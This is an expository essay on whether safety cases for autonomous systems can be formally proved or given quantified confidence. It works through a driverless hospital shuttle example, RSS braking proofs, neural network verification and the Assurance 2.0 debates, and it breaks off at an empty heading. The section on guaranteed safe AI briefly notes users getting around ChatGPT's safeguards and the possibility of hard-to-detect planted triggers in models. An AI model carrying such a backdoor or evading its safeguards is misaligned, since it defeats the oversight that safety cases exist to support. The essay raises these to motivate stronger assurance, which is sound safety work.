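# Whether safety cases for autonomous systems can be proved or given a measured level of confidence

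## What a safety case is, and what proving or quantifying one would mean

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. The company that builds or operates the system usually writes the case, and a regulator, a customer or an independent assessor reads it and decides whether the system may go into service. In Britain, nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil installations need one, and developers of driverless cars have also adopted the method. Engineers use the wider term "assurance case" for an argument of the same form about any critical property, such as security.

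Earlier safety laws prescribed specific remedies for known hazards. *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) recounts what followed the 1862 accident at Hartley Colliery, when the beam of a pumping engine broke and blocked the mine's only shaft. The accident suffocated 204 miners, and Britain then required at least two shafts or outlets for every seam. Inspectors can easily check compliance with such a rule, but it doesn't protect against hazards that have not yet caused deaths.

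By the 1970s a British committee on safety and health at work had concluded that rules of this kind were not keeping varied workplaces safe. According to *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016), the committee's reasons were that firms complied without thinking, and so missed chances to reduce risk, and that rules took so long to make that they were often out of date when they took effect. Britain therefore required operators to assess their own risks, choose controls, commission independent audits and revisit this work as technology changed. The approach later spread to offshore oil and gas, railways, defense equipment, cars and some American medical devices.

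That freedom makes review harder. An inspector can check a rule about mineshafts by counting them, but somebody has to judge an argument on its merits. Rushby's largest worry about custom-written cases is that each one will get few independent reviewers.

### The parts of a case

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, and the top claim is the one the whole case supports. Argument steps connect each claim to the subclaims or evidence beneath it. Evidence includes test reports, design analyses and operating records. Some steps also need a sideclaim, a condition that must hold for the step to be sound. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, concede that a sideclaim is logically just another premise. They keep it separate because most of the remaining doubt is often about such conditions.

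Many engineers draw their safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram language that originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. The current rules are in the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021), from the Assurance Case Working Group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British association. A line with a solid arrowhead runs from a claim to whatever supports it. A line with a hollow arrowhead runs to context, assumptions and justifications. A hollow diamond under a claim marks it as unfinished. The rules forbid loops so that no claim can support itself.

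Here is a small invented case, for a driverless shuttle that carries passengers around a hospital campus on one fixed loop.

| Part | Content | Shape in GSN |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | The shuttle is acceptably safe to carry passengers without a driver on the campus loop, in daylight, at up to 20 km/h | Rectangle |
| Argument step | Argue over each hazard on the list | Parallelogram |
| Hazard claim 1 | The risk of hitting a pedestrian is acceptably low | Rectangle |
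| Hazard claim 2 | The risk of leaving the lane is acceptably low | Rectangle |
| Evidence for claim 1 | Track trials in which dummies move into the shuttle's path | Circle |
| Evidence for claim 2 | Lane-keeping trials on the loop, wet and dry | Circle |
| Sideclaim | The list of hazards is complete | Oval marked "A", for assumption |

Suppose both sets of trials go perfectly, but the doors can close on a passenger's coat without any sensor detecting it. Both hazard claims are still true, but the top claim may well be false because the list of hazards omits this third one.

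The working group uses almost the same sentence, "All credible hazards have been identified", as its example of an assumption. GSN defines an assumption as a statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported, and its rules allow no evidence beneath it. So the least certain sentence in the shuttle case can appear in the diagram with no support. An author who wants to defend it has to redraw it as a claim and build an argument below it. Bloomfield and Rushby's scheme lets a sideclaim have its own supporting argument from the start. The working group acknowledges that drawing an argument in GSN does not establish that the argument is true.

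### Why autonomy strains the method

On an ordinary bus, the driver might see the coat in the mirror. Human drivers deal with many hazards that nobody wrote down, and a safety case for a driverless vehicle can't rely on them to do so. It is also harder to specify what the vehicle should do when something goes wrong. Correa-Jullian, Grimstad and colleagues (2023), in *Proceedings of the 4th International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety*, point out that an autonomous system may have no single safe state to fall back to, since the safest state depends on the situation. For example, the shuttle should stop immediately if a pedestrian steps out, but not if stopping would block the ambulance entrance.

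Learned components add another difficulty because nobody writes the rules they follow. A developer trains a pedestrian detector on examples, then measures how well it tells a person from a lamp post. Correa-Jullian and colleagues compare such a component with a human safety driver, whom a company can train and test thoroughly but who may still act in ways that nobody, including the driver, can explain afterwards. They recommend writing a baseline case for one fixed version of the software, including its training data, because a later update, such as retraining, may invalidate the argument.

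The environment also matters. *Evolving Perspective of Safety, Reliability, and Security of Autonomous Systems* (Morozov, Grimstad and colleagues, 2025) contrasts warehouses, where mobile robots have spread quickly because their tasks are clearly defined, with roads, where manual, assisted and autonomous driving mix. Trains take a long time to stop, but their surroundings are structured enough for prediction. A shuttle on a fixed loop falls somewhere between a train and a taxi in how predictable its surroundings are. The gap with older technology remains. *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2025) proposes extensions to conventional methods that, combined, "may go some way" to reducing it.

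### Four meanings of rigor

People who ask for a rigorous safety case may mean any of four things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

Proving that software meets its specification is called formal verification. The proof is mathematical and applies to a model of the system. For the shuttle, a team might prove that the controller commands full braking whenever the detector reports an obstacle within stopping distance. A successful proof covers every input the model allows, including the millions that no test would reach. It does not cover a detector that misses the pedestrian, brakes that slip on wet leaves, or a specification that requires the wrong behavior. Rushby wrote in 2015 that investigators had traced some serious airplane incidents to faulty requirements that the software carried out, but none to faulty software.

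Proving a safety case can also mean *showing that the whole argument is logically sound*, which requires valid steps and true premises. The braking proof would be one piece of evidence inside such an argument. The step from the hazard claims to the top claim is valid if the top claim must be true whenever both hazard claims and the sideclaim are true. Logicians call a step like that deductive, and they call a step that only makes its conclusion likely inductive. Checking for validity reveals missing premises. The shuttle case needs another premise, because two risks that are each acceptable may not be acceptable when added together. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), the founding paper of a method that aims at deductive steps throughout, suggests marking such gaps by attaching a sideclaim that reads "something missing here" and leaving it without evidence.

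Logic can settle whether a safety case's argument is valid, but not whether its premises are true, which depends on facts about brakes, doors and pedestrians. Rushby rules out an absolute guarantee because the circumstances a system might meet, and the ways it might fail, are potentially infinite, while the people examining them have finite time and money.

A claim in a safety case can include a probability. "The shuttle injures fewer than one pedestrian per million miles" is still either true or false, and the number in it describes the shuttle. Some nuclear safety cases state a probability of failure on demand in the top claim, and *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) expressly allows claims that state probabilities. Such claims need different evidence. Twenty successful trials with dummies may persuade someone that the shuttle stops for pedestrians, but they are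 far too few to support a rate per million miles.

Confidence in a claim X is the assessors' degree of belief in it, written P(X), and doubt is 1 − P(X). If they are 95% sure that the claim is true, P(X) is 0.95. Bloomfield and Rushby insist that these figures are subjective judgments, preferably reached by consensus among a group of assessors. Two competent assessors can therefore give different numbers for the same shuttle. A number is still appealing because, as *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) points out, a safety case usually makes a yes-or-no claim, which leaves the decision-maker unsure how far to believe it.

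The two kinds of probability can appear in one sentence, and then they are easy to mix up. Let r be the shuttle's true rate of pedestrian injuries per million miles. The claim is that r is below 1, and the assessors are 95% confident of it:

P(r < 1) = 0.95

This does not mean that 5% of trips end in an injury. Nor does it mean that the assessors should expect fewer than one injury per million miles. Suppose they think that, if the claim is false, the rate is about 100. Their expected rate could then be as high as

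0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 5.95

which is nearly six times the limit in the claim, and five of those six injuries come from the 5% of doubt. A high confidence figure is not much comfort until somebody has asked how bad things would be if the claim were wrong.

The two probabilities reflect two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is chance in the world; Bloomfield and Rushby's example is how many sensors will fail during a mission. Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge about the world, such as whether a body of evidence is conclusive. If the shuttle's laser scanner fails on average once in 10,000 hours, uncertainty about which day it will fail is aleatoric, while uncertainty about whether that average is correct is epistemic. More testing improves the estimate of the average without making the scanner more reliable, whereas adding a second scanner lowers the chance that the shuttle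 has no working scanner. Spending money can reduce both kinds of uncertainty but can't eliminate either. Bloomfield and Rushby tentatively suggest that a safety case could handle aleatoric uncertainty within its claims and epistemic uncertainty through confidence in those claims.

An incomplete hazard list is a lack of knowledge that repeating the same tests may not fix. Repeating the dummy trials a thousand times would make the estimate for pedestrians more precise but provide no information about the doors.

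### What specialists disagree about

In September 2023, 39 participants from 30 organizations met in Southampton and online for the International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety to discuss safety cases. They came from universities, industry and government, including the American agencies that oversee nuclear plants and investigate transport accidents. Correa-Jullian and colleagues, who wrote up the discussions, report "multiple conflicting viewpoints" on the use of safety cases. They don't say who held which view or report any votes, so their account shows which questions were open but not how many people took each side.

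Completeness was one of these questions. The write-up compares a safety case to three versions of a jigsaw puzzle. In the simplest, a standard supplies the pieces and the developer shows that they are all there. Many autonomous systems have no such standard, so in the second version the developer must also argue that each piece is appropriate, and in the third, the most demanding, that no piece is missing. It was unclear how to argue that last point. The suggestions were to use several different methods of risk analysis and a team with varied expertise, perhaps with independent moderators from outside the industry. These are sensible ways to miss fewer hazards, but they do not establish the shuttle's sideclaim. The background paper for the same workshop says it is generally accepted that nobody can guarantee a complete set of hazard scenarios.

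The write-up asks developers to disclose the uncertainty in their claims, assumptions and evidence, and to quantify it "when possible", even for unknown unknowns. It is hard to see how anyone could use the hazard list itself to quantify uncertainty about hazards nobody has thought of. That would require other evidence, such as a record of how often earlier lists turned out to be incomplete. The background paper describes propagating uncertainty through a safety case as an unsolved research problem.

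Participants also considered avoiding the problem by simplifying the environment the system operates in. A fenced lane would keep most pedestrians out of the shuttle's path and shorten the list of hazards. Correa-Jullian and colleagues think a simpler operating environment may be more viable than a more capable system, but they leave open whether dedicated lanes would convince the public or other stakeholders. Another proposal, which they credit to the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, is a "negative safety case", in which a third party argues that the system is unsafe. It is meant to counter confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports what one already believes.

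It was also unclear what "acceptably" should mean in the top claim. Ships without crews must be at least as safe as ships with them, but the workshop left open whether autonomous systems in general should meet a higher standard than the best human operators. When the series met again in Krakow in 2024, with 30 participants, Morozov and colleagues were still asking who decides what risk is acceptable, which no proof or probability can answer.

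The sharpest disagreement in the wider literature is about putting numbers on claims. Graydon and Holloway of NASA looked at twelve proposed techniques and found little evidence that any of them would give trustworthy results when used by working safety engineers. They fear that people may trust a calculated figure more than they should because it looks rigorous. Bloomfield and Rushby answer that numbers help when different parts of a system pose different risks and someone needs defensible reasons for deciding where cheaper evidence is enough.

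They also offer a historical example for each side, one of a verbal estimate that misled people and one of numerical estimates that did. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the failure. Before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, engineers were seriously worried about its seals in cold weather, while managers relied on risk figures that left out much of what they did not know. Neither example involved a safety case with a calculated confidence, so they explain why each side is worried but don't show which is right.

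## What formal proof can establish about an autonomous system

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of mathematical driving rules, illustrates what a proof about a driverless car looks like. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed the rules, which came from Mobileye, a company that develops self-driving technology. The paper aimed to prove that a car that follows the rules never causes a crash. It did not try to prove that the car will never be in one, because a car surrounded by others on a busy highway cannot stop them from hitting it, and a car that avoided all such positions would have to stay parked.

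The rules express five common-sense principles as equations: don't hit the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on your right of way, be careful where visibility is poor, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another. The rule about the car in front is the easiest to work through.

### A following distance with a proof

Suppose the lead car suddenly brakes as hard as it can. In the worst case, the following car keeps accelerating until its software responds, and then brakes no harder than its guaranteed minimum. The smallest gap that still prevents a collision is

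d = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B)

Here v is the following car's speed and w is the lead car's. The following car's response time is ρ, and a is the most it might accelerate during that time. It then brakes at b or harder, while the lead car never brakes harder than B. The first two terms give the distance the following car covers before it responds, the third gives its braking distance, and the last gives the lead car's braking distance. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

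Let both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 s, a = 3, b = 4 and B = 8, all three in m/s². Then

d = 10 + 0.375 + 57.8 − 25 ≈ 43.2 m

The proof that this gap is enough works by induction. A gap is dangerous if it is smaller than d, and safe otherwise. Once the gap becomes dangerous, the following car has 0.5 s to respond and must then brake at 4 m/s² or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. If a safe gap stays safe forever, there is no crash, because the cars can't touch without first coming dangerously close. If it becomes dangerous, it must first shrink to d, and the formula makes d long enough for the following car to stop. The car therefore reaches its next safe moment without a crash, and the same reasoning applies from there. The argument covers every pattern of braking and accelerating that the rules allow.

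If rain cuts the following car's braking from 4 to 3 m/s², the formula requires a gap of 62.4 m. If the software still uses 4 m/s² and keeps a gap of 43.2 m, the following car can hit the stopped lead car at almost 11 m/s (39 km/h), half the speed it had when it began to brake. The theorem is still true, but it no longer applies to this car because it covers only cars that can brake at 4 m/s².

| What the two cars can do, both at 20 m/s | Gap needed |
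|---|---|
| Following car brakes at 4 m/s², lead car at up to 8 | 43.2 m |
| Rain cuts the following car's braking to 3 | 62.4 m |
| Rain weakens both cars in proportion, to 3 and 6 | 54.1 m |
| Following car brakes at 4, lead car can stop instantly | 68.2 m |

The last row shows the drawback of caution. Because the braking ability of the car ahead is unknown, a cautious designer would choose a large B. At the extreme, the following car would treat every car ahead as if it were standing still, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that traffic could not flow normally if cars did this. They want regulators to settle on reasonable values, and they accept that wet roads, ice and snow may need different ones. Another part of the car then has to detect these conditions, which the theorem does not cover.

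### What checking the proof by machine added

A proof assistant is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. In *Modeling and Analysing Cyber-Physical Systems in HOL-CSP*, Crisafulli, Taha and Wolff used one called Isabelle to check the RSS argument and found gaps in the original pencil-and-paper proof. As they reconstruct it, the proof relied on the inference that if the lead car is ahead at both the start and end of a short interval, the two cars never collide during it. They drew pairs of position curves that meet this condition but cross in between. The conclusion was still true, but it needed a different proof.

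Their proof shows that the rules always keep the gap between the cars larger than the difference between their braking distances. That difference counts as zero when it is negative, so the gap never closes. The proof took 700 lines for two cars and about 100 more for any number of cars in a lane. They also proved that a shorter gap is safe if the software uses the car's actual acceleration instead of the maximum. With the numbers above, a car cruising at a steady 20 m/s would need 35 m instead of 43 m. Sideways movement was the hardest part because cars can drift both left and right, and it took 64 separate cases.

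Crisafulli and colleagues also wrote down what the theorem takes for granted:

- Every car's sensors give the exact position, speed and acceleration of every other car.
- A car's acceleration is exactly what its software chose, with no glitch or outside force.
- No car mistakes one kind of road user for another.
- All drivers follow the same strategy.
- All cars stay on their lanes.

They call the assumption about sensors unrealistic. For a safety case, a list of assumptions like this may be as useful as the proof, because each one is a sideclaim that needs supporting evidence. They also used the following-distance proof to define four classes of road tests, one for each kind of dangerous gap that needed its own argument, because they thought software is most likely to go wrong where the reasoning changes.

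A proof about equations does not cover the program in the car. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) narrows that gap. It describes a proof, in a different proof assistant, that RSS prevents collisions in the direction of travel, followed by a translation of the model into Python code that preserves the proof. Monitors then measured how well the motion of simulated cars agreed with the model. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes RSS as more a way of breaking safety down into concrete, checkable conditions than a way of driving. Formal proof can show that meeting the conditions is enough, but engineers have to measure whether a particular car meets them on a particular road.

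### What the designer has to know in advance

*Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Fulton, Hunt and colleagues, 2020) traces the difficulty to three assumptions that proofs about moving machines usually make. Its illustrative example is a car approaching a stop sign. The software may brake at any time, but it may accelerate only if the car could still stop before the sign after one more control step at full acceleration. For the hospital shuttle travelling at 5 m/s, with braking of 4 m/s², acceleration of 1 m/s² and a new decision every tenth of a second, this condition allows acceleration only if the sign is at least 3.8 m away.

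The proof assumes that the software has the sign's correct position. A real shuttle has to estimate that position from camera images and laser readings. Fulton and colleagues tried to address this problem in the Atari game Road Runner. Their learning program located the car and the coyote by matching stored pictures against the screen, and a formally derived rule then blocked any move that would be unsafe given those positions. They acknowledge that the method does not ensure that the matching is reliable, and a hospital campus is much harder to match against stored pictures than a game screen.

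The designer must also know what everyone else might do. The model has to include every action they could take, though it can leave open which one they choose. RSS, for example, allows the lead car to brake at any rate up to 8 m/s². If a visitor turns back in the middle of the crossing to pick up a dropped phone, and the model doesn't include that behavior, the proof doesn't cover the shuttle at that moment.

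Finally, the equations of motion have to be accurate enough to predict the effect of each action. The wet road violates this assumption. Fulton and colleagues recommend checking such assumptions continually while the system runs. A car could compare the braking its software commands with the braking it gets, and increase its following distance when the two differ. That would help on a long wet drive, but less if the car doesn't brake hard that day until the emergency.

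It is also unclear what a system should do when it detects that its model is wrong. In the Road Runner experiments, penalizing the program for proposing unsafe moves lowered its performance and didn't steer it away from unsafe states. A version that learned the effects of its own actions built better safety rules than those the researchers had derived from their prior assumptions. The researchers call these experiments exploratory, and mistakes made during learning do less harm in a game than on a road.

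### Proofs about neural networks

Driverless vehicles use neural networks to find pedestrians and signs, and researchers can now prove some things about such networks with great precision. A typical task is to prove that every image that differs from a given photograph by at most a small number ε in each pixel gets the same label. There are too many such images to test one by one, so the leading tools pass whole ranges of values through the network, layer by layer. If the lowest possible score for the right label is above the highest possible score for any other, the property holds for all the images. If the ranges are too wide to show this, the tool splits the problem into smaller pieces and tries again until it finishes or runs out of time.

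An annual competition compares these tools. It awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one, which discourages guessing. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked seven tools on 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) ranked 13 tools on problems that included image classifiers and vision transformers, a newer type of image network. α,β-CROWN won in both years. In 2025, its developers added a technique that more than halved its running time on one family of problems.

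These rankings are a poor guide to how much of the problem is solved, because the best tool on each set of problems scores 100 for that set whether it solves all of them or only a few. Both competition reports still describe neural network verification as an open problem. *Clip-and-Verify*, by Zhou, Chavez and other developers of the winning tool, describes it as NP-complete, which means no known method is fast in every case.

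Formal proof is limited by the lack of mathematical definitions as well as by speed. Proving that a network gives the same label to every slightly altered version of a photograph doesn't show that it will label the next photograph correctly. To prove that a detector finds pedestrians, one would need a mathematical definition of which images contain a pedestrian, and networks are trained for this task largely because no one has such a definition. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop held by the US National Science Foundation, notes that formal verification often can't deal with properties that depend on meaning, because these usually can't be defined mathematically. It also contrasts the small pixel changes that researchers study with the changes that rain or fog causes in images from an outdoor camera.

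A proof may not even hold for the network as it runs on a computer, because many verification methods reason about exact real numbers, while computers round. Earlier competitions allowed a small tolerance when they checked a counterexample, an input offered as evidence that a property fails. Ladner and colleagues explain that one tool could therefore correctly prove a property while another submitted an accepted counterexample to it. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample that depends on the tolerance can no longer overturn a proof. But whether the property holds for an input very close to the boundary can still depend on how a particular machine does its arithmetic, and the organizers say that no rule of theirs can remove this. These differences are tiny and matter much less for a shuttle than fog does.

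A sensible response is to verify the parts that have clear specifications. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends this for systems built around foundation models, the large general-purpose networks behind current AI products. It proposes proofs for components and their interfaces, chosen for what they contribute to the argument about the whole system. For the shuttle, that would mean a proof for the braking controller and other evidence for the pedestrian detector, such as its measured error rate in different weather.

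### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes extending this kind of reasoning from following distances to advanced AI, using three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A *safety specification* describes which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it fails to. In the Isabelle work on RSS, the equations of motion are the world model, the specification is that no two cars collide, and Isabelle is the verifier.

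Dalrymple and colleagues think that developers of sufficiently dangerous systems should have to supply a quantitative guarantee of safety, as they say society already expects for aircraft and nuclear plants. Their main reason is that testing finds only the failures that testers manage to trigger. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A model could also contain a deliberately planted trigger that is cryptographically hard to detect.

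The hard part is the world model, which has to include all the future effects of the system that bear on the specification and, where feasible, include too many effects rather than too few. A few equations may be enough for a car that follows another car. But proving that a DNA synthesizer never makes anything harmful to people would require a model of what every possible sequence does inside a human body, and nobody has such a model. Even with perfect laws of biology, somebody would have to measure the body's starting state in enough detail to apply them. The synthesizer's owner would also have to establish that the physical machine matches the one in the proof. A factory defect or a tampered chip would break the match, so the proof would have to come with physical inspections for as long as the machine is in use.

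Supporters of the approach have a good answer to part of this. Engineers design bridges by following rules whose range of validity they know, without simulating every atom, and a proof assistant could check that a given design obeys those rules. Some proofs about the future don't require a simulation either. A swinging pendulum never gains energy unless something pushes it, which is enough to show that it will otherwise never rise above its starting height. Supporters can also choose narrower specifications, such as that the synthesizer refuses every sequence on a list of known pathogens. A proof of that would be mostly about software, and it would be useful, but it wouldn't cover pathogens that aren't on the list.

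The comparison with bridges both supports and weakens the proposal. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that a deeper theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. Engineers could test that theory against many bridges, including the ones that fell. There is no comparable body of tested rules for what happens when a highly capable AI system acts among people, and the proposal calls for the guarantee before any catastrophe has provided such data.

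A more modest aim is provable safety modulo assumptions, meaning safety that follows if a published list of assumptions holds. For a driverless car, one version would combine a verified operating system, sensors with measured failure rates, and a simple verified program that blocks any command from the learned driver that breaks the RSS rules. Progress would then mean shortening the list or finding better evidence for the assumptions on it. This approach suits a safety case well because the assumptions can go directly into the argument as sideclaims.

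The difficulty now lies in the blocking program. If its designers assume that any pedestrian may step out at any moment, the shuttle will hardly move when the crossing outside the hospital is busy. If they assume that pedestrians obey the signals, the shuttle can move, but the proof covers only pedestrians who do. The shuttle's makers might still show that it was not to blame for an accident, but its safety case has to show that the risk of hitting a pedestrian is acceptably low, whoever is at fault. That risk depends on how often people step out, which has to be measured.

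### An argument that proof must fail in principle

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) argues that verifying AI safety also faces a purely mathematical barrier, which no amount of computing power can overcome. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have a low complexity, because a one-line program can print them. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because listing them is the shortest way to describe them.

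Hasan encodes one episode of an AI system's behavior as a string x, which contains the input, the output and the policy that the output should obey. P(x) is the statement that the output does obey the policy, and K(x) is the complexity of the string. Take any proof system that proves only true statements and whose proofs a computer can list. Hasan's theorem is that, once n is large enough, the system can't prove any statement of the form

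P(x) and K(x) > n

Suppose the formal system could prove statements of the form K(x) > n for arbitrarily large n. Then a program could search through all possible proofs, stop at the first one that establishes K(x) > n for some x, and print that x. The program would need only a fixed set of instructions and roughly log n bits to store n, so for large n it would be shorter than n bits. This contradicts the proof that x has no description that short.

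The theorem is correct, but it doesn't support Hasan's conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify all the compliant cases above a given complexity. The theorem rules out proving P(x) and K(x) > n together, and the obstacle is entirely in proving K(x) > n. The theorem would still hold for a policy that every string satisfies, even though anyone can verify such a policy for any string. A safety case needs to prove only P(x). For example, a policy might require that the gap in a driving log never fall below 43.2 m. Sensor noise makes the log of a real journey extremely complex in Kolmogorov's sense, but a simple program can still check the policy by reading the log line by line.

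Hasan's own recommendation supports the same point. Hasan recommends attaching to each output a proof that it obeys the policy and having a checker confirm the proof. But Hasan defines verification from the start as the existence of such a proof, so if the stated conclusion were right, the remedy would fail for the same cases.

No single method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will ever issue a certain command. Engineers avoid this limit by writing safety-critical programs in a form they can verify and rejecting the rest. A verifier that rejects some safe programs may be burdensome to use, but every program it accepts still meets the specification.

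### What proofs cost, and what AI changes

For most of the field's history, the strongest practical argument against formal proof has been the amount of work it takes. The standard example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the program that controls a computer's memory and decides which other programs may run). In 2009, its developers completed a machine-checked proof that about 8,700 lines of code met their specification. Writing the kernel took roughly two person-years, while the proof took about 20, including the tools they had to build for it. Few companies would do ten times the work of writing their software to prove it correct, and they would have to redo some of it whenever the software changed.

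AI systems can now write machine-checked proofs, including proofs of research-level mathematics. The same ability applies to software, because the statement that a program meets its specification is also a theorem. No one has to trust the AI system that wrote the proof, because a proof assistant such as Isabelle checks every step with a small logical core, regardless of whether a person or a machine wrote the proof. A developer could require an untrusted AI system to deliver each new piece of control software with a proof, and discard anything that fails the check.

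*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) listed five challenges: modeling the environment, writing the specification, modeling the system, building powerful enough computational tools, and designing systems to be correct by construction. AI that writes proofs clearly helps with the last two, and may help with modeling the system, at least where the system is ordinary code. The shuttle's developers could redo the proof of their braking controller after every update. Crisafulli and colleagues report that rerunning their RSS proofs after a change takes only a few minutes. If AI repaired the steps that no longer work, proofs might be almost as quick to redo after larger changes.

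A proof checker cannot establish that the environment assumptions or the specification are right, because it has no access to the road or the designer's intentions. Suppose someone enters 7 m/s² instead of 4 for the following car's braking. The formula then gives a safe gap of 18 m instead of 43 m, and the proof is still valid. An AI system could write that proof in seconds, and the checker would be right to accept it. Such mistakes may even become more common when proofs are quick to produce, since a team that has to spend years on a theorem has more reason to think hard about what it states. If an AI system writes the specification as well as the proof, a person still has to read the specification and decide whether it describes the shuttle they want.

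AI can also help with some of that by drafting specifications, looking for cases they leave out and suggesting experiments. A checker can't certify these suggestions as it certifies a proof, though, and no theorem will cover a hazard that nobody thinks of. We can only check the number 4 by taking the shuttle out and measuring whether it can brake that hard on wet leaves.

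## Whether the whole argument can be made logically sound

A proof about the shuttle's braking controller is only one piece of evidence in its safety case. Some engineers want the whole argument to be sound, with valid steps and true premises.

In a valid deductive step, true premises guarantee the conclusion. In an inductive step, they only support it, so new evidence can overturn the conclusion while every premise remains true. Graydon's *Formal Assurance Arguments* describes an inductive step that most safety cases contain, which concludes that every hazard is under control because the hazard analysis was adequate and every hazard it identified is under control. An accident caused by a hazard the analysis missed would refute that conclusion.

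### Moving the doubt into a sideclaim

The two hazard claims alone support only the conclusion that the shuttle is probably acceptably safe. Adding a sideclaim that these are the only hazards, and that their risks are acceptable together as well as separately, makes the step deductive, so the conclusion no longer needs "probably".

This doesn't give anyone more reason to think the shuttle is safe. Suppose the reviewers accept both hazard claims but see a 10% chance that the list omits a hazard serious enough to make the shuttle unsafe, such as one involving the doors. In the first version, they are 90% confident that the conclusion follows. In the second, they are certain that it follows but only 90% confident in the sideclaim. Either way, they are 90% confident that the shuttle is safe.

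Rushby (2017) argues in *Assurance and Assurance Cases* that the added premise is "not a trick", because it gives reviewers a specific sentence to challenge. They can ask which method the hazard analysis used, how carefully the team applied it and how well it has worked before. An inductive step leaves a missing premise unidentified. If the people writing the case know anything about that premise, leaving it out is irresponsible, and if they know nothing about it, they can't tell how much doubt it creates. Reviewers can also check a very large case one deductive step at a time, because no step relies on another part of the case to fill its gap.

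Graydon answers that rewriting the hazard step in this way would "merely relocate the unavoidable induction". In the shuttle case, suppose the evidence for the sideclaim is that six engineers spent four weeks on a standard hazard analysis of the campus loop. That shows they did the analysis, but concluding that their list is complete requires another sideclaim, that an analysis like this finds every hazard on a route like this one. The team could support that with the method's record on earlier vehicles, but would then have to argue that the shuttle is similar enough to those vehicles. At some point the reviewers have to accept a premise that the evidence doesn't guarantee. Rushby concedes that, strictly speaking, all safety cases are inductive, but wants to confine the induction to the steps that bring in evidence.

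So the two agree about the logic and disagree about whether moving the doubt is worth the effort. One example in favor of moving it comes from *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), which openly mixes deductive, inductive, analogical and statistical arguments. One argument it classes as deductive is that a system is safe because its developers followed a recognized standard. That step is deductive only with the sideclaim that every system built to the standard is safe, and few engineers would endorse that claim if they had to write it out.

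### How Assurance 2.0 builds an argument

The founding paper of *Assurance 2.0* calls for steps that are "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary". *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) allows only five kinds of step, called blocks.

| Block | What it does | Example from the shuttle case |
|---|---|---|
| Concretion | Makes a vague claim precise | "Acceptably safe" becomes a limit on injuries per million miles |
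| Decomposition | Splits a claim into parts | One subclaim for each hazard |
| Substitution | Replaces a claim with one about something else | A claim about the brakes becomes a claim about a model of them |
| Calculation | Works out one value from others | Stopping distance from speed, response time and braking |
| Evidence incorporation | Connects a claim to evidence | The trial report supports a claim about what happened in the trials |

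Evidence usually enters the argument in two steps. The first supports a claim about "something measured", in this case that the shuttle stopped in time in all 20 trials with dummies. The second infers a claim about "something useful", that the shuttle stops in time for pedestrians on the loop. This inference needs a reason to believe that the dummies were enough like the people on a hospital campus, some of whom use wheelchairs or walk behind open umbrellas.

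Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the difference with a case from the Second World War. The US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armor to its planes. Returning planes had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines, which seemed to favor armoring the fuselage. But the measured claim covered only planes that had returned. The statistician Abraham Wald realized that planes with heavy engine damage had not come back, and advised armoring the engines.

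Reviewers also have to ask whether they would have seen the same evidence if the claim were false. If a mediocre detector would also stop for 20 adult-sized dummies in good light, the trials are weak evidence that this detector is good. Another 20 trials of the same kind would add little compared with what a different kind of evidence might add. Bloomfield and Rushby offer formulas for weighing evidence in this way but also accept informal judgments.

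Software can check the argument's structure. Bloomfield and Rushby's tool checks that the claims connect to a single top claim and that every branch ends in evidence, a stated assumption, a reference to a separate argument or a doubt that the team has decided to accept. It doesn't interpret the claims, so an argument that the brakes work because the seats are blue could pass. The tool treats each step as sound unless a person objects, so people have to decide whether the premises guarantee the conclusion.

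### Defeaters and the doubts that remain

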